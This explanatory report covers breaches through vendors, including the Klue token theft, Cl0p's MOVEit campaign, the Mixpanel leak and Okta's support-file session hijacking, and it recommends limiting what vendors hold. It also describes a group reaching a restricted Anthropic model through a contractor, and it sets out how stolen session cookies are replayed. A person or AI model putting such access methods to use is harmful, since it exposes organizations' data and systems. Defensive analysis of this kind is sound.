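# Breaches through vendors and service providers, and which access restrictions limit them

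## How a breach at a vendor gets past an organization's own controls

A vendor is any outside company or contractor that supplies software, hosting, data, labour or support. A vendor breach is a break-in at a vendor that exposes the data or systems of the organizations it serves. A company that develops AI models has ordinary vendors (payroll, sales software, cloud hosting) and two kinds that most businesses lack. Data vendors supply training data, or the people who produce and grade it. Inference providers run AI models for customers on their own machines, and may need the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to do so. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Vendors also have their own vendors, known as fourth parties, with which the developer usually has no contract.

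Most security controls guard an organization's own equipment. A firewall filters traffic at the edge of its network. Login checks, such as requiring a phone code as well as a password, apply to anyone who signs in to its accounts. Monitoring software records what happens on its machines. None of these controls cover a payroll company's servers, so a thief who copies staff records there sets off no alarm at the employer. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, notes in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that in mass data thefts the whole attack often happens outside the victim's network.

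Some vendors connect to the organization's systems, so an attacker who comes in through them has to pass the organization's controls. Those controls still tend to fail because the attacker uses a credential that the organization issued. The login check accepts the credential because it is genuine, and the monitoring software records a familiar account reading data it is allowed to read. Coveware writes that attackers in the intrusions it saw in late 2025 "are not breaking controls so much as operating within them".

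### Four routes through a vendor

1. Attackers steal data that the vendor stores. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a software provider to the American health industry, exposed millions of personal records, according to Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025).
2. Attackers use the vendor's valid credentials against the organization. In June 2026 a group calling itself Icarus stole access tokens from Klue, a sales-intelligence service, and copied its customers' records out of Salesforce with them, as FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) describes.
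3. The vendor's software has a flaw, or someone has planted malicious code in it. Microsoft (2026) found 32 maliciously altered packages, in more than 90 versions, under a Red Hat name on npm, a public registry from which developers download code.
4. Someone who works for the vendor misuses their access. In April 2026 a group reached Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, partly because one member was an Anthropic contractor, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg.

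Little of the Klue breach touched anything the victims controlled. Klue's product connects to its customers' sales systems, so Klue stored their OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one application act inside another on a user's or company's behalf without the password. The attackers got into Klue's internal systems through a compromised service account, which is an account used by a program rather than a person. On 11 June they pushed out a code update that could collect the customers' tokens, according to *Icarus Threat Group Claims Salesforce Data Theft in Klue Supply Chain Breach* (2026) from RH-ISAC, a group through which retail and hospitality companies share threat information. Klue noticed something unusual on 12 June. The attackers used the tokens to access Salesforce directly and exported customer records in bulk with automated scripts.

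More than a dozen organizations confirmed that the breach had affected them, including the security companies LastPass, BeyondTrust, Huntress and Recorded Future. It's hard to blame poor firewalls, because the break-in happened at Klue and the attackers exported the data from Salesforce's servers to their own. A customer could have spotted the theft in its Salesforce log. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, tells its members to search that log for unfamiliar addresses and rapid automated queries.

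Vendor breaches can expose several kinds of credentials, including OAuth tokens, session tokens and API keys. A session token proves that a user has already logged in, so anyone who copies it can act as that user without a password or phone code. An API key is a long-lived secret string that lets one program use another program's service. The limits set by the issuer determine how useful a stolen key or token is to a thief. A credential's scope is the list of actions and data it permits. An address allowlist makes a system accept the credential only from named network addresses, so a copy fails on the thief's own machine. Rotation replaces the credential so that the old one stops working.

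Real cases often combine the routes. In the 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer product, many organizations lost data because one of their vendors ran the flawed software. In 2025, attackers stole tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales chat tool, and used them to take data from a second vendor's platform. The later attack on Klue followed much the same course.

The 2024 attack on customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, is harder to classify as a vendor breach. An attacker used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of about 165 customers, without breaching Snowflake itself in the usual sense. Verizon reports that about 80% of the accounts involved had previously had credentials exposed, and that Snowflake did not then require a second login check. Customers could have secured their accounts themselves, even though Snowflake held the data.

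Evidence on misuse by vendors' workers is more limited. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access to Mythos through a vendor's environment, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* describes no direct break-in at Anthropic. The group behind the alleged access reportedly used information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a data vendor, to guess where to find the model. If so, a leak at one vendor made a person's access at another more useful.

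The statistics don't help much here either. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes a breach to a business partner only if the partner started the incident, and such breaches were uncommon. But Verizon classes independent contractors as insiders, along with employees, so the insider figures probably include some misuse by outside workers.

### Holdings and reach

The damage a vendor's breach can do to an organization depends on the vendor's holdings and its reach. Holdings are the organization's data and secrets stored on the vendor's systems. Reach is the set of the organization's systems and data that the vendor's credentials can open. An organization reduces holdings by sending less or having the vendor delete more, and reduces reach by narrowing or withdrawing credentials. Reducing one may not reduce the other.

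In 2013, attackers breached the retailer Target through a heating and air-conditioning contractor. This is the standard example of a vendor that holds little data but has broad access, and Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) still uses it to explain what a third-party breach is. The contractor had no obvious need for Target's customer records, but its network connection was enough to let the attackers in.

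A company that processes files or claims for others may store millions of records without having a login to any customer's network. Restricting network access would not protect those records, because a thief can take them directly from the vendor. A cloud host may have both large amounts of customer data and extensive network access, while a supplier that only sends invoices has little of either. The contract's price and the vendor's fame are poor guides to how much data or access a vendor has.

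The data a vendor stores can also give attackers access to its customers' systems if it includes credentials. Klue held customers' tokens, and Okta, which manages logins for other companies, had session tokens in customer support files when attackers broke into its support system in 2023. An inventory that lists only "customer data" or "source code" would leave out these tokens.

### Who uses these routes, and why it pays

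Most of the evidence concerns organized criminals, who are drawn by the number of victims they can reach through one break-in. The group Cl0p developed a method for this in 2021. According to Coveware, it buys a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has issued a fix, in a widely used file-transfer or storage product. It breaks into as many installations as it can before anyone notices and copies the data of as many customers as it can. It then demands money from each customer separately, without encrypting anything.

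The first campaign, against users of Accellion's file-transfer product, hit more than 100 organizations. Coveware estimates that close to 25% paid and that Cl0p probably made tens of millions of dollars from a flaw that reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. The payment rate then fell to close to 20% in the GoAnywhere campaign of 2023 and about 2.5% in the MOVEit campaign later that year. Coveware recorded no payments in the 2024 campaign against users of Cleo, another file-transfer product. Victims had learned that they still had to notify regulators if they paid, and that paying did not stop the thieves from keeping the data.

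These are one firm's estimates, and a falling payment rate doesn't necessarily mean that the attacks are becoming unprofitable. The MOVEit campaign affected 2,000 to 3,000 organizations, directly or indirectly. If 2.5% of them paid, that would be 50 to 75 payers, probably more than in the Accellion campaign. Coveware expects criminals to return to encrypting files, which puts more pressure on victims, but it also says that data-theft campaigns persist because they are cheap to run and easy to scale.

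Besides extorting victims, attackers can make money from a vendor breach by selling the access they gain. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026), citing Google's research, describes how a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in several software projects, including LiteLLM, a library that developers use to connect programs to AI models. The group harvested cloud keys and code-repository tokens and later sold the access to ransomware crews. The fact that few victims now pay ransoms makes little difference to an organization that loses confidential research this way.

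State attackers use the same routes with more patience and money. In the SolarWinds attack, they hijacked the software maker's development process and sent its customers a malicious update. In 2025 a state group kept long-term access to the development systems of F5, a maker of networking equipment, and took source code along with details of flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. A group with that material can prepare attacks that customers have no patch for.

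Verizon attributes close to 15% of the breaches in its 2026 edition to state-affiliated attackers, and acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data. Nearly all the well-documented vendor cases involve criminals. A restriction that stopped an extortion group has been tested in a real attack, but it may not stop an intelligence service.

### How often a third party is involved

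The share of breaches involving a third party has more than tripled in two editions of Verizon's breach report. Verizon has published the report for 19 years, and this is the figure people quote most often.

| Edition | Period covered | Confirmed breaches | Third-party share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nov 2022 – Oct 2023 | 10,626 | 15% |
| 2025 | Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | 12,195 | 30% |
| 2026 | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 | more than 22,000 | 48% |

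When Verizon introduced its measure of third-party breaches in 2024, it chose the broadest reading of "third party". The measure includes breaches where a business partner was the way in, breaches of data held by an outside processor, and malicious software updates like those in the SolarWinds attack. It also includes attacks through flaws in software the organization bought, which Verizon called the controversial part. It excludes attacks that exploit a customer's own misconfiguration of installed software.

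The reasoning behind the rule is that an organization could avoid some of these breaches by choosing vendors with better records. Alex Pinto, who leads the research, defended the rule in a webinar by saying that the choice of vendor influences whether a customer is vulnerable, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Verizon's 2025 edition acknowledges that some definitions would not count vulnerable software. The 2026 edition keeps the rule and sorts cases by whether the vendor supplies software, hosts data or has a connection into the organization.

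The software rule makes a large difference. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches, excluding errors and insider misuse, began with an exploited software flaw, up from 20% the year before. That is roughly 28% of all breaches, up from 16%, while third-party breaches rose from 30% to 48% of the total. These are rough conversions, and some of the flaws will have been in software that the victims wrote themselves. But if most were in bought products, about half of the "third-party" breaches may have started when an attacker broke into the organization's own servers through a faulty product, and such breaches may also account for a good part of the latest rise. Limiting the data a vendor held or the systems it could reach would not have helped in these cases, though faster patching might have where a patch existed.

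Verizon draws its cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and cyber insurers, and from its own investigations and publicly disclosed breaches. It calls this a sample of convenience, and the contributors change from year to year. It counts a breach only where someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party. For the 2026 edition, Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data from large public extortion and espionage campaigns. These are the kind of campaign in which one vendor's flaw produces hundreds of victims, each counted as a breach. In the 2024 edition, Verizon tied 1,567 breach notifications to MOVEit alone. The stated margin of error for breaches, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, covers chance in the sampling but not changes in what Verizon collects.

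The third-party share could also have risen because another category shrank. Breaches that Verizon files under miscellaneous errors, such as sending records to the wrong person, fell from 25% of the total in the 2024 edition to 8% in 2026. If none of those breaches involved a vendor, excluding them would still leave the third-party share rising from 20% to 52%, so the drop in errors explains little of the increase. The change in collection could explain more, but nobody outside Verizon can say how much.

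Mass campaigns through vendors seem to have become a much bigger part of the known breaches. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the 2026 edition, warns against using the percentages to estimate the odds that a particular company will suffer such a breach, because they describe organizations that attackers had already breached and leave out attacks that failed or went unnoticed. The 48% figure also does not mean that vendors' systems are 60% less safe than they were a year earlier. The data stop in October 2025, and Verizon (2026) pointed out on publication that they predate the latest frontier AI models.

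Black Kite, which sells vendor risk assessments, found 136 verified vendor breaches in 2025, with 719 downstream companies publicly named, or about five per vendor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Huge “Shadow Layer” of Organizations Hit by Supply Chain Attacks* (2026). The same vendors reported about 26,000 more corporate victims without naming them. This suggests that most organizations caught in a vendor's breach are never publicly named, though one year's count cannot confirm a trend.

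## Listing what each vendor holds and reducing it

Most of the organizations that lost data in Cl0p's 2023 attacks on the file-transfer product MOVEit lost it through a vendor, or a vendor's vendor, that was running the product.

Organizations use a file-transfer server to exchange files that are too large or too sensitive for email. One side uploads a file, such as a payroll run or a batch of insurance claims, and the other logs in through a web page to download it. Transfers can also run automatically on a schedule. Outside partners need to reach the server, so it is usually accessible from the internet. A file stays on the server until someone deletes it or an automatic rule removes it.

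### A theft over a holiday weekend

The attacks began on 27 May 2023, the Saturday of Memorial Day weekend, according to *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Cl0p had a zero-day that let an outsider send commands to the database behind MOVEit's web page without logging in. The group used it to plant a small program on each server, named to resemble one of MOVEit's own files, and then downloaded whatever was there.

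Much of this was automated. Kroll's *MOVEit Vulnerability Investigations Uncover Additional Exfiltration Method* (2023) describes two cases in which the attackers went from breaking in to preparing the theft in under 15 minutes, then sent thousands of automated requests over the next few hours. Kroll, which investigates breaches for victims, also found traces of the same attackers in older server logs. According to its *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023), they had been testing the flaw since July 2021 and collecting the identification number of each organization they could reach. Kroll thinks Cl0p already had a working attack on MOVEit when it stole data from users of GoAnywhere, a rival product, in early 2023, and chose to run the two campaigns one after the other.

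Progress Software, the American company that makes MOVEit, announced the flaw and released a patch on 31 May. The timeline in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Reported Breach HR23-00282* (2024) shows that this came too late to protect some customers, including the province's registry of pregnancies, births and young children. Attackers planted their program on the registry's server on 28 May and copied 120 files at about 12:30 on 31 May. Progress sent its warning at about 14:00, an hour and a half after the files were copied, so it would have been too late even if the registry's email filter had not quarantined it. The registry responded quickly and had contained the breach by about 18:00.

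Patching still helped organizations Cl0p had not yet stolen from, but it could not protect data the group had already taken. Progress had to patch two more critical flaws in June.

### Counting the victims

The count of MOVEit victims kept rising for a year as vendors worked out whose data they had lost and told their customers. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* kept the most widely quoted tally. Cybersecurity Dive reported early figures in mid-2023, and TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations* gave Emsisoft's count that September.

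| Date | Organizations | People | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | more than 600 | 40 million | Cybersecurity Dive |
| September 2023 | 2,095 | 62.1 million | TechTarget |
| 1 January 2024 | more than 2,700 | 93.3 million | Cybersecurity Dive |
| 28 June 2024 | 2,773 | 95.8 million | Emsisoft |

The June 2024 figure is the closest to a final tally. It comes from breach notifications, company filings and Cl0p's website, so it misses victims who never disclosed the breach. It also counts some people more than once, because several organizations lost records about them.

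In January 2024, Cybersecurity Dive estimated that Cl0p had broken directly into at least 100 MOVEit customers, and found that 84% of the known victims had lost their data through a vendor. Those victims had no MOVEit server to patch. The remaining 16% is about 430 organizations, most of which presumably ran MOVEit themselves, so the true number of break-ins is probably well over 100.

Much of the exposure came through a few servers. The National Student Clearinghouse, which verifies student records for American colleges, exposed data from 1,009 of them. PBI Research Services, whose customers include insurers and pension funds, exposed at least 63 organizations, and nine of those in turn exposed at least 354 more. Together these are about 1,400 organizations, roughly half of all known victims, though some colleges are counted under both vendors.

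### Six letters to Colorado State University

Colorado State University did not use MOVEit directly, but six of its vendors told it that they had lost its data in the attacks. They were the National Student Clearinghouse and five pension and insurance companies: TIAA, Corebridge Financial, Genworth Financial, Sun Life and The Hartford. A spokeswoman told Cybersecurity Dive that nothing indicated the university had more vendors than other victims.

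The TIAA records were lost through a fourth party, PBI. The university's staff had pensions with TIAA, which sent their records to PBI, and Cl0p stole them from PBI's MOVEit server. The university had chosen TIAA, but it had no say in TIAA's choice of PBI or PBI's choice of software. A timeline in CS Hub's *IOTW* shows that PBI lost Genworth's records too, so two of the university's six letters probably came from the breach of a single server at a company it had not hired.

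Emsisoft mentions victims whose vendor used a contractor whose subcontractor used MOVEit. With that many companies involved, an organization may not learn where its data went until it receives a breach notification letter.

### Cl0p's later campaigns

In its latest campaign, in August 2026, Cl0p moved beyond file-transfer products like MOVEit and Cleo. It used a flaw in Windchill and FlexPLM, software from the American company PTC that manufacturers use to manage product designs. Reuters' *Hacking group claims mass data theft from Shell, Philips, GE, Fiserv* (2026) reported that the group claimed to have stolen data from nearly 50 companies. Kovacs (2026), in *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign*, lists the medical-equipment maker Mindray and the lens maker Largan Precision among the names on Cl0p's site, and Paganini (2026), in *Cl0p Targets 40+ Organizations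 Through PTC Windchill Flaw*, gives a similar count. These are a criminal group's claims, and any downstream victims may take months to come out, as PBI's did in 2023.

The Windchill campaign shows that deleting files can't fully solve the problem. A manufacturer has to keep the designs it is building from, whereas a transfer server can be nearly empty most of the time.

Relying on thieves to delete stolen data is unsafe. In June 2023 Cl0p announced that it had erased the data it stole from governments and police forces, but six weeks later it listed the British and Irish communications regulators on its leak site. Kobie (2026) reports in *Cyber criminal groups suffer from the same security weaknesses they routinely exploit* that a rival group, ShinyHunters, claimed in September 2026 to have hacked Cl0p itself, and that experts warned earlier victims' data could leak again.

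### Finding the vendors

An organization that wants to reduce what its vendors hold first needs a list of those vendors. The list can start from the payment ledger, which omits free tools and anything a team bought on a company card. Expense claims catch some of these. The login system records which outside services staff sign in to with their work accounts, and the administrators of the email, code and document systems can list every outside application that holds an access token for those systems. Asking each team what it uses still turns up tools missing from all these records. In its MOVEit advisory, CISA tells organizations to identify unauthorized as well as authorized software, for much the same reason.

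Old tools are easy to overlook. The government of Nova Scotia, Canada, began using MOVEit in 2006 and adopted a policy requiring privacy assessments in 2008. It did not assess MOVEit then, or when it rewrote the policy in 2018. In *MOVEit File Transfer System Privacy Breach*, Ralph (2025), the province's privacy commissioner at the time, judged that an assessment could have revealed that staff were using the server for storage. The government completed an assessment in March 2025, 19 years after it began using MOVEit (Nova Scotia Government, 2026).

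Former vendors belong on the list too, until they have confirmed in writing that they deleted everything. The website Pornhub stopped working with the analytics company Mixpanel in 2021, but data that attackers stole from Mixpanel in 2025 included records of some Pornhub subscribers, according to Security Affairs' *Pornhub targeted in extortion attempt following Mixpanel breach exposing user activity*.

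### What to write down

For each vendor, the register needs four facts:

- **Holdings.** These should be listed field by field. "Customer data" is too vague to act on, because it could mean a list of company names or a folder of passport scans. The best evidence is an export of what the vendor actually has, since contracts tend to describe what somebody planned to send. Keys and tokens count as holdings.
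- **Reach.** This covers every login, key, token and network connection that the vendor has, and what each one opens.
- **Retention period.** The entry should give the number of days after which the vendor deletes a record, and say whether that includes backups.
- **Fourth parties.** The organization has to ask which other companies receive the data and which product carries the files to them. Few vendors volunteer the second answer, and for PBI's customers it was the one that mattered.

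Nobody can trace every chain of vendors to its end. It makes sense to trace the chain further for the few holdings whose exposure would do serious harm, and to check whether several vendors rely on the same fourth party. AI features add links to these chains because an application's maker may pass text to an outside inference provider, as Notion did when it sent transcripts to Fireworks AI.

### Which reductions would have worked against MOVEit

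Once the organization has filled in the register, it can decide for each holding whether to stop sending the data, remove its identifiers, encrypt it under a key the vendor lacks, or have the vendor delete it on a schedule. The MOVEit thefts are a good test of these choices because the attackers took whatever they found. TechTarget reported that Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in June 2023 that, as far as the agency knew, the attackers were stealing only what was on the application "at the precise time that the intrusion occurs".

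That remark suggests that deletion is very effective, and the Nova Scotia investigation supports it. MOVEit kept files for 14 days by default, but staff could override this, and some left files on the server for much longer. The government had set no rule of its own. The thieves took data on an estimated 100,000 people, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for Nova Scotia (2025), and the government sent about 168,000 letters because many people appeared in more than one file. Ralph concluded that files removed on a reasonable schedule would not have been stolen, which is nearly true by definition. It would be more useful to know how many of the stolen files were past their 14 days, but Ralph said only "much of the personal information", because her office had no budget for technical analysis and conducted no interviews.

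The Ontario registry breach shows that deletion deadlines don't protect files still being transferred. The registry lost records of about 3.4 million people, some dating back to January 2010, and afterwards adopted a rule that files must leave the transfer server within a set time. But the commissioner's letter describes the stolen files as being in the process of transfer. A file uploaded last week can contain 13 years of records, and a 14-day rule would not yet require its deletion. To protect those people, the registry would have had to send smaller extracts or remove the names.

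Removing identifiers limits the harm from a theft no matter when it happens. The registry had done some of this. The stolen files contained no social insurance numbers, bank details or email addresses, and some sensitive fields, such as mental health diagnoses, appeared as arbitrary codes. But the files did contain names, birth dates, health card numbers and test results. They were less useful for bank fraud than they might have been, but they still exposed people's pregnancies.

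Encryption is the protection that organizations are most likely to overestimate. The registry encrypted all data on its server with 256-bit AES, a strong standard, and the attackers read the files anyway. A transfer server has to decrypt a file before sending it to an authorized user, so it has the keys. Kroll found that the attackers' program called MOVEit's own functions to fetch the keys and decrypt files. When a vendor encrypts data "at rest", the data is protected from someone who steals the disk but not from someone who takes over the application.

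Encrypting files under a key the vendor lacks keeps them unreadable to a thief on the transfer server, provided the sender encrypts them before uploading and the recipient decrypts them on another machine. An analyst quoted by SC Media said the data Cl0p stole was exposed unless companies had taken extra steps to encrypt it. But many vendors need to read what they receive. PBI, for example, could not have matched pension records it was unable to decrypt. Its customers could still have protected the copies on the transfer server, which were the ones Cl0p took.

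Several standard defences would have made little or no difference. The flaw bypassed administrators' second login check. Isolating the server from the rest of the network is sensible, but investigators found no sign that the attackers tried to move beyond it in the Ontario breach, and CISA reports the same of the GoAnywhere campaign. Restricting vendors' access would not have helped Colorado State. According to Progress, MOVEit already met the compliance requirements of several regulated industries.

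Organizations that ran their own servers could have limited such exposure. Nova Scotia, for example, could have enforced a default that came with the product. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that victims could do little to prevent the exposure short of keeping paper records, which is closer to the truth for Colorado State. A pension provider needs to know who its members are, and one university can't easily dictate how long TIAA's contractor keeps a file. But the university could have asked whether all six vendors needed every field they received, and required them to delete the data and hold their own contractors to the same condition.

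Institutions also need to check that vendors meet such a condition. After a breach at PowerSchool, which stores student records for 20 Ontario school boards and the province's education ministry, the Ontario commissioner found that even where contracts had adequate terms, the institutions had not enforced them. The unenforced terms included data-retention schedules, according to Chaudhary in *IPC Rules*.

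### What Mixpanel held about OpenAI's users

The 2025 breach at Mixpanel is an example of a leak from a vendor that held fairly little data. Mixpanel measures how people use websites, and OpenAI used it on the site where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. An attacker exported customer data, and Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the affected records on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day.

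OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that the records may have included names, email addresses, approximate location, browser and operating system, the website each person had come from, and account numbers. The attacker could not take chats, requests to the models, passwords, API keys, session tokens or payment details from Mixpanel because Mixpanel did not have them. OpenAI therefore told customers that they did not need to reset passwords or replace keys. Limiting the data it sent to Mixpanel spared OpenAI's many thousands of developers that work.

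The names and addresses were still useful to a criminal. Someone who knows that a person manages an OpenAI account, and knows the account number, can write a convincing fake message from OpenAI. OpenAI warned its users to expect this.

OpenAI could probably have avoided most of that risk as well. It says it used Mixpanel to understand how people used the product. An analytics vendor normally needs to recognize returning visitors for that purpose, and a random number works as well as a name. If OpenAI had kept the table linking numbers to people on its own systems, the thief would have gotten browser versions and cities without the names attached. Some work would have been harder, such as looking up a customer's visits after a complaint, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

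OpenAI's first notice described those affected as users of its API. In December it added that some ChatGPT users were also affected, because they had filed help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer site. It had already notified them, so the correction changed only the public description. A short label for a data feed can easily leave people out, and a register entry reading "API users" would have missed these ChatGPT users.

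OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach. Dropping a vendor limits the data it receives in future but doesn't affect the copy the thief already has. In August 2026 attackers also used a zero-day in Metabase, another analytics tool, to reach data that the software company Cypress held there, according to Cypress's chief executive, Gribble, in *Cypress Security Incident*.

### A register for five vendors

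Calder is a fictional AI developer with 600 employees. Its security team has found five vendors that hold significant amounts of company data. The team found one of them, a meeting transcription service, only through expense claims.

| Vendor | Holdings | Reach | Fourth parties | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | Payslips, bank details, tax numbers | None | Cloud host, bank | Keep for three years |
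| Web analytics | Page visits with names and email addresses | None | Cloud host | Delete after 30 days |
| Support desk | Customer tickets and attachments | API key that looks up customer accounts | Inference provider | Delete after 30 days |
| Data vendor | Prompts, model answers and grades | Login to Calder's grading site | Staffing agency, file-transfer service | Delete after 30 days |
| Meeting transcriber | Transcripts of staff meetings | OAuth token for staff calendars | Speech-recognition company | Delete after 30 days |

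All five vendors have been keeping everything for three years. The number of records a thief finds is the number the vendor receives each day multiplied by the number of days it keeps them. Three years is 1,095 days, so the analytics vendor, which receives 4,000 records a day, has 4.38 million. With 30-day retention, it would have 120,000.

| Vendor | New records | Exposed at three years | Exposed after the change |
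|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | 600 a month | 21,600 | 21,600 |
| Web analytics | 4,000 a day | 4,380,000 | 120,000 |
| Support desk | 300 a day | 328,500 | 9,000 |
| Data vendor | 2,000 a day | 2,190,000 | 60,000 |
| Meeting transcriber | 40 a day | 43,800 | 1,200 |
| Total | | 6,963,900 | 211,800 |

The total falls by 97%. The calculation assumes that records arrive at a steady rate, each vendor has served Calder for at least three years, deletion reaches the backups, and a thief copies everything on a single day. It also assumes that Calder must keep three years of payslips available at the payroll company, so that row doesn't change. Payroll's share of the exposed records therefore rises from 0.3% to 10%. Payroll records also include the bank details, so they are the obvious place to try encryption or cut fields next.

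The single-day assumption fits the MOVEit thefts well, but some intruders stay longer. If an intruder had access to the analytics vendor's systems for 60 days and copied new records as they came in, the loss would be 90 days' worth, or 360,000 records instead of 120,000. Short retention is therefore less effective when a vendor is slow to notice a break-in.

Deleting old records can also reduce the number of people exposed by much less than the number of records. Suppose the analytics vendor's 120,000 monthly records come from 40,000 regular users who each visit three times. Deleting everything older than 30 days removes their history but leaves all 40,000 names and email addresses for a thief to copy. Replacing the names and email addresses with random numbers protects those people, and is a smaller loss for Calder than giving up three years of usage trends.

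Calder can keep old support tickets and graded answers that the vendor will delete by exporting them to its own storage before the 30 days are up. The exported data is safer only if Calder's controls are better than the vendor's.

The meeting transcripts are the smallest entry in the table at 1,200, but they might do the most damage if they leaked. A month of research meetings could reveal what Calder is training, what isn't working and when it plans to release. Cutting retention from three years to 30 days deletes the old transcripts but leaves the recent ones, which a competitor would most like to read. Calder should therefore stop sending research meetings to the vendor altogether, by barring the tool from them or running transcription on its own machines.

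## Keeping live credentials out of support cases

A vendor register can easily miss the files that staff attach to support tickets. In autumn 2023, an intruder used such attachments to hijack sessions at five Okta customers.

Employees at a company that uses Okta sign in once to open email, code and other work applications. An Okta administrator decides who gets an account, what each account can open and which checks people must pass to sign in. Anyone who takes over an administrator's session can therefore create accounts or change how everyone else signs in.

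### A saved password

Okta's chief security officer traced the break-in to a service account that could view and update support cases (Bradbury, 2023, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*). An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on an Okta laptop and saved the service account's username and password to that Google account. Okta thinks the intruder most likely got them by compromising the Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

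The intruder needed nothing else. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) explains that a company can't protect a service account with a phone code in the usual way. It quotes Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, who argued that Okta should have limited which network addresses the account could be used from, and that senior people at Okta were responsible.

Okta had already had trouble with access to support systems in January 2022, when the hacking group Lapsus$ got in through a machine at Sitel, an outside firm that handled some of Okta's customer support. Okta then tightened its security requirements for such firms (Okta, 2022), but the 2023 intruder used one of Okta's own accounts.

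From 28 September to 17 October, the intruder had access to files belonging to 134 Okta customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Some of the files were browser recordings containing session tokens, which the intruder used to hijack sessions at five of the customers.

### Why the recordings contained tokens

To diagnose a problem with a web page, a support engineer wants to see exactly what the browser and the server sent each other, which browsers can save in a HAR (HTTP Archive) file. Johnson explains in *Introducing HAR Sanitizer* that the file can hold every request and response, with cookies and precise timings, and that a customer would otherwise need dozens of manual steps to gather the same information. According to Bradbury's *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, Okta's support staff routinely asked for these files.

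A recording of a logged-in page usually includes the session token:

1. The administrator enters a password and passes the second check.
2. The server sends the browser a session token, stored as a cookie.
3. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request, and the server checks the cookie instead of asking for the password again.
4. The HAR file saves those requests, cookie included.
5. Someone who obtains the file loads the cookie into another browser, and the server treats that browser as the administrator's until the session ends.

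BeyondTrust's administrator had logged in with FIDO2, a standard that resists phishing and often uses a physical key, and the stolen session still worked.

1Password, which makes a password manager, tested this. Its *Security Incident report* (2023) describes how its IT staff made a new recording and its security team loaded the cookies into a different browser and repeated what the intruder had done.

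### Twenty days from the first report to confirmation

1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, the day after the intruder got in. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, and the two companies met four times in four days. On 2 October, BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling privileged accounts, reported an attack. The next day it asked for Okta's security team to take the case, because its investigation pointed to Okta's support system. A third customer reported trouble on 12 October. Okta confirmed the breach to its customers on 19 October, 20 days after 1Password's first report.

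Part of the delay came from the support system's logs, which used different types of entry for files opened within a support case and files opened from the general "Files" tab. The intruder used the tab, and Okta's investigators searched only the entries linked to cases, so they missed the downloads for 14 days. They found the service account after BeyondTrust gave them one of the intruder's network addresses on 13 October, and they disabled the account on 17 October.

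The same quirk misled 1Password. Okta's logs showed that no support engineer had opened the recording before the attack. 1Password tested the log by downloading the file from the case, and the download appeared. But the intruder had not gone through the case, and 1Password's leading theory became the mistaken one that the employee's laptop had malware.

On 2 October, three days after 1Password's report, BeyondTrust uploaded its recording because an Okta support agent had asked for it. If Okta had stopped requesting recordings while it investigated, the intruder could not have taken that one.

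On 29 November Okta disclosed that the intruder had also downloaded a report containing the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, except customers in two separate government environments. BeyondTrust puts the number at 18,400 people. Okta said the report contained no other contact details for 99.6% of them. Okta's notice, which a member of the MalwareTips forum copied into the thread *Hackers Stole Access Tokens from Okta’s Support Unit*, dates the download to 28 September, so the intruder had held the list for two months before Okta disclosed it.

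Many of the people on the list were Okta administrators, and 6% of Okta's customers let administrators log in without multi-factor authentication. That made the list useful for phishing, even though it contained no passwords.

### What happened at three customers

1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare each published an account of the attack. Cloudflare runs network and security services for websites and companies.

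| Customer | What the intruder tried | What stopped or revealed it | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 29 September | Open the employee's dashboard, connect a second login service, list the administrators | Okta blocked the dashboard, and an automatic email about the list alerted the employee | The second login service, until staff removed it |
| BeyondTrust, 2 October | Open the administrator console and the dashboard, create an account | A device rule blocked the console, a login prompt blocked the dashboard, and monitoring raised an alert | A new account, until staff disabled it |
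| Cloudflare, 18 October | Use an administrator's session | Cloudflare's own monitoring | Two employee accounts within Okta |

At 1Password, the intruder changed and switched on a connection that would let people log in through Google. This could have become a way back in after the stolen session expired. The intruder returned on 2 October to use it, but 1Password had removed it over the weekend. The company got its early warning by luck, when Okta emailed the employee about a report the intruder had requested. Some of the intruder's other actions, such as viewing groups, left no log entries. Canahuati (2023), in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*, says that the intruder reached no user data and that the attack did not affect 1Password's Google systems.

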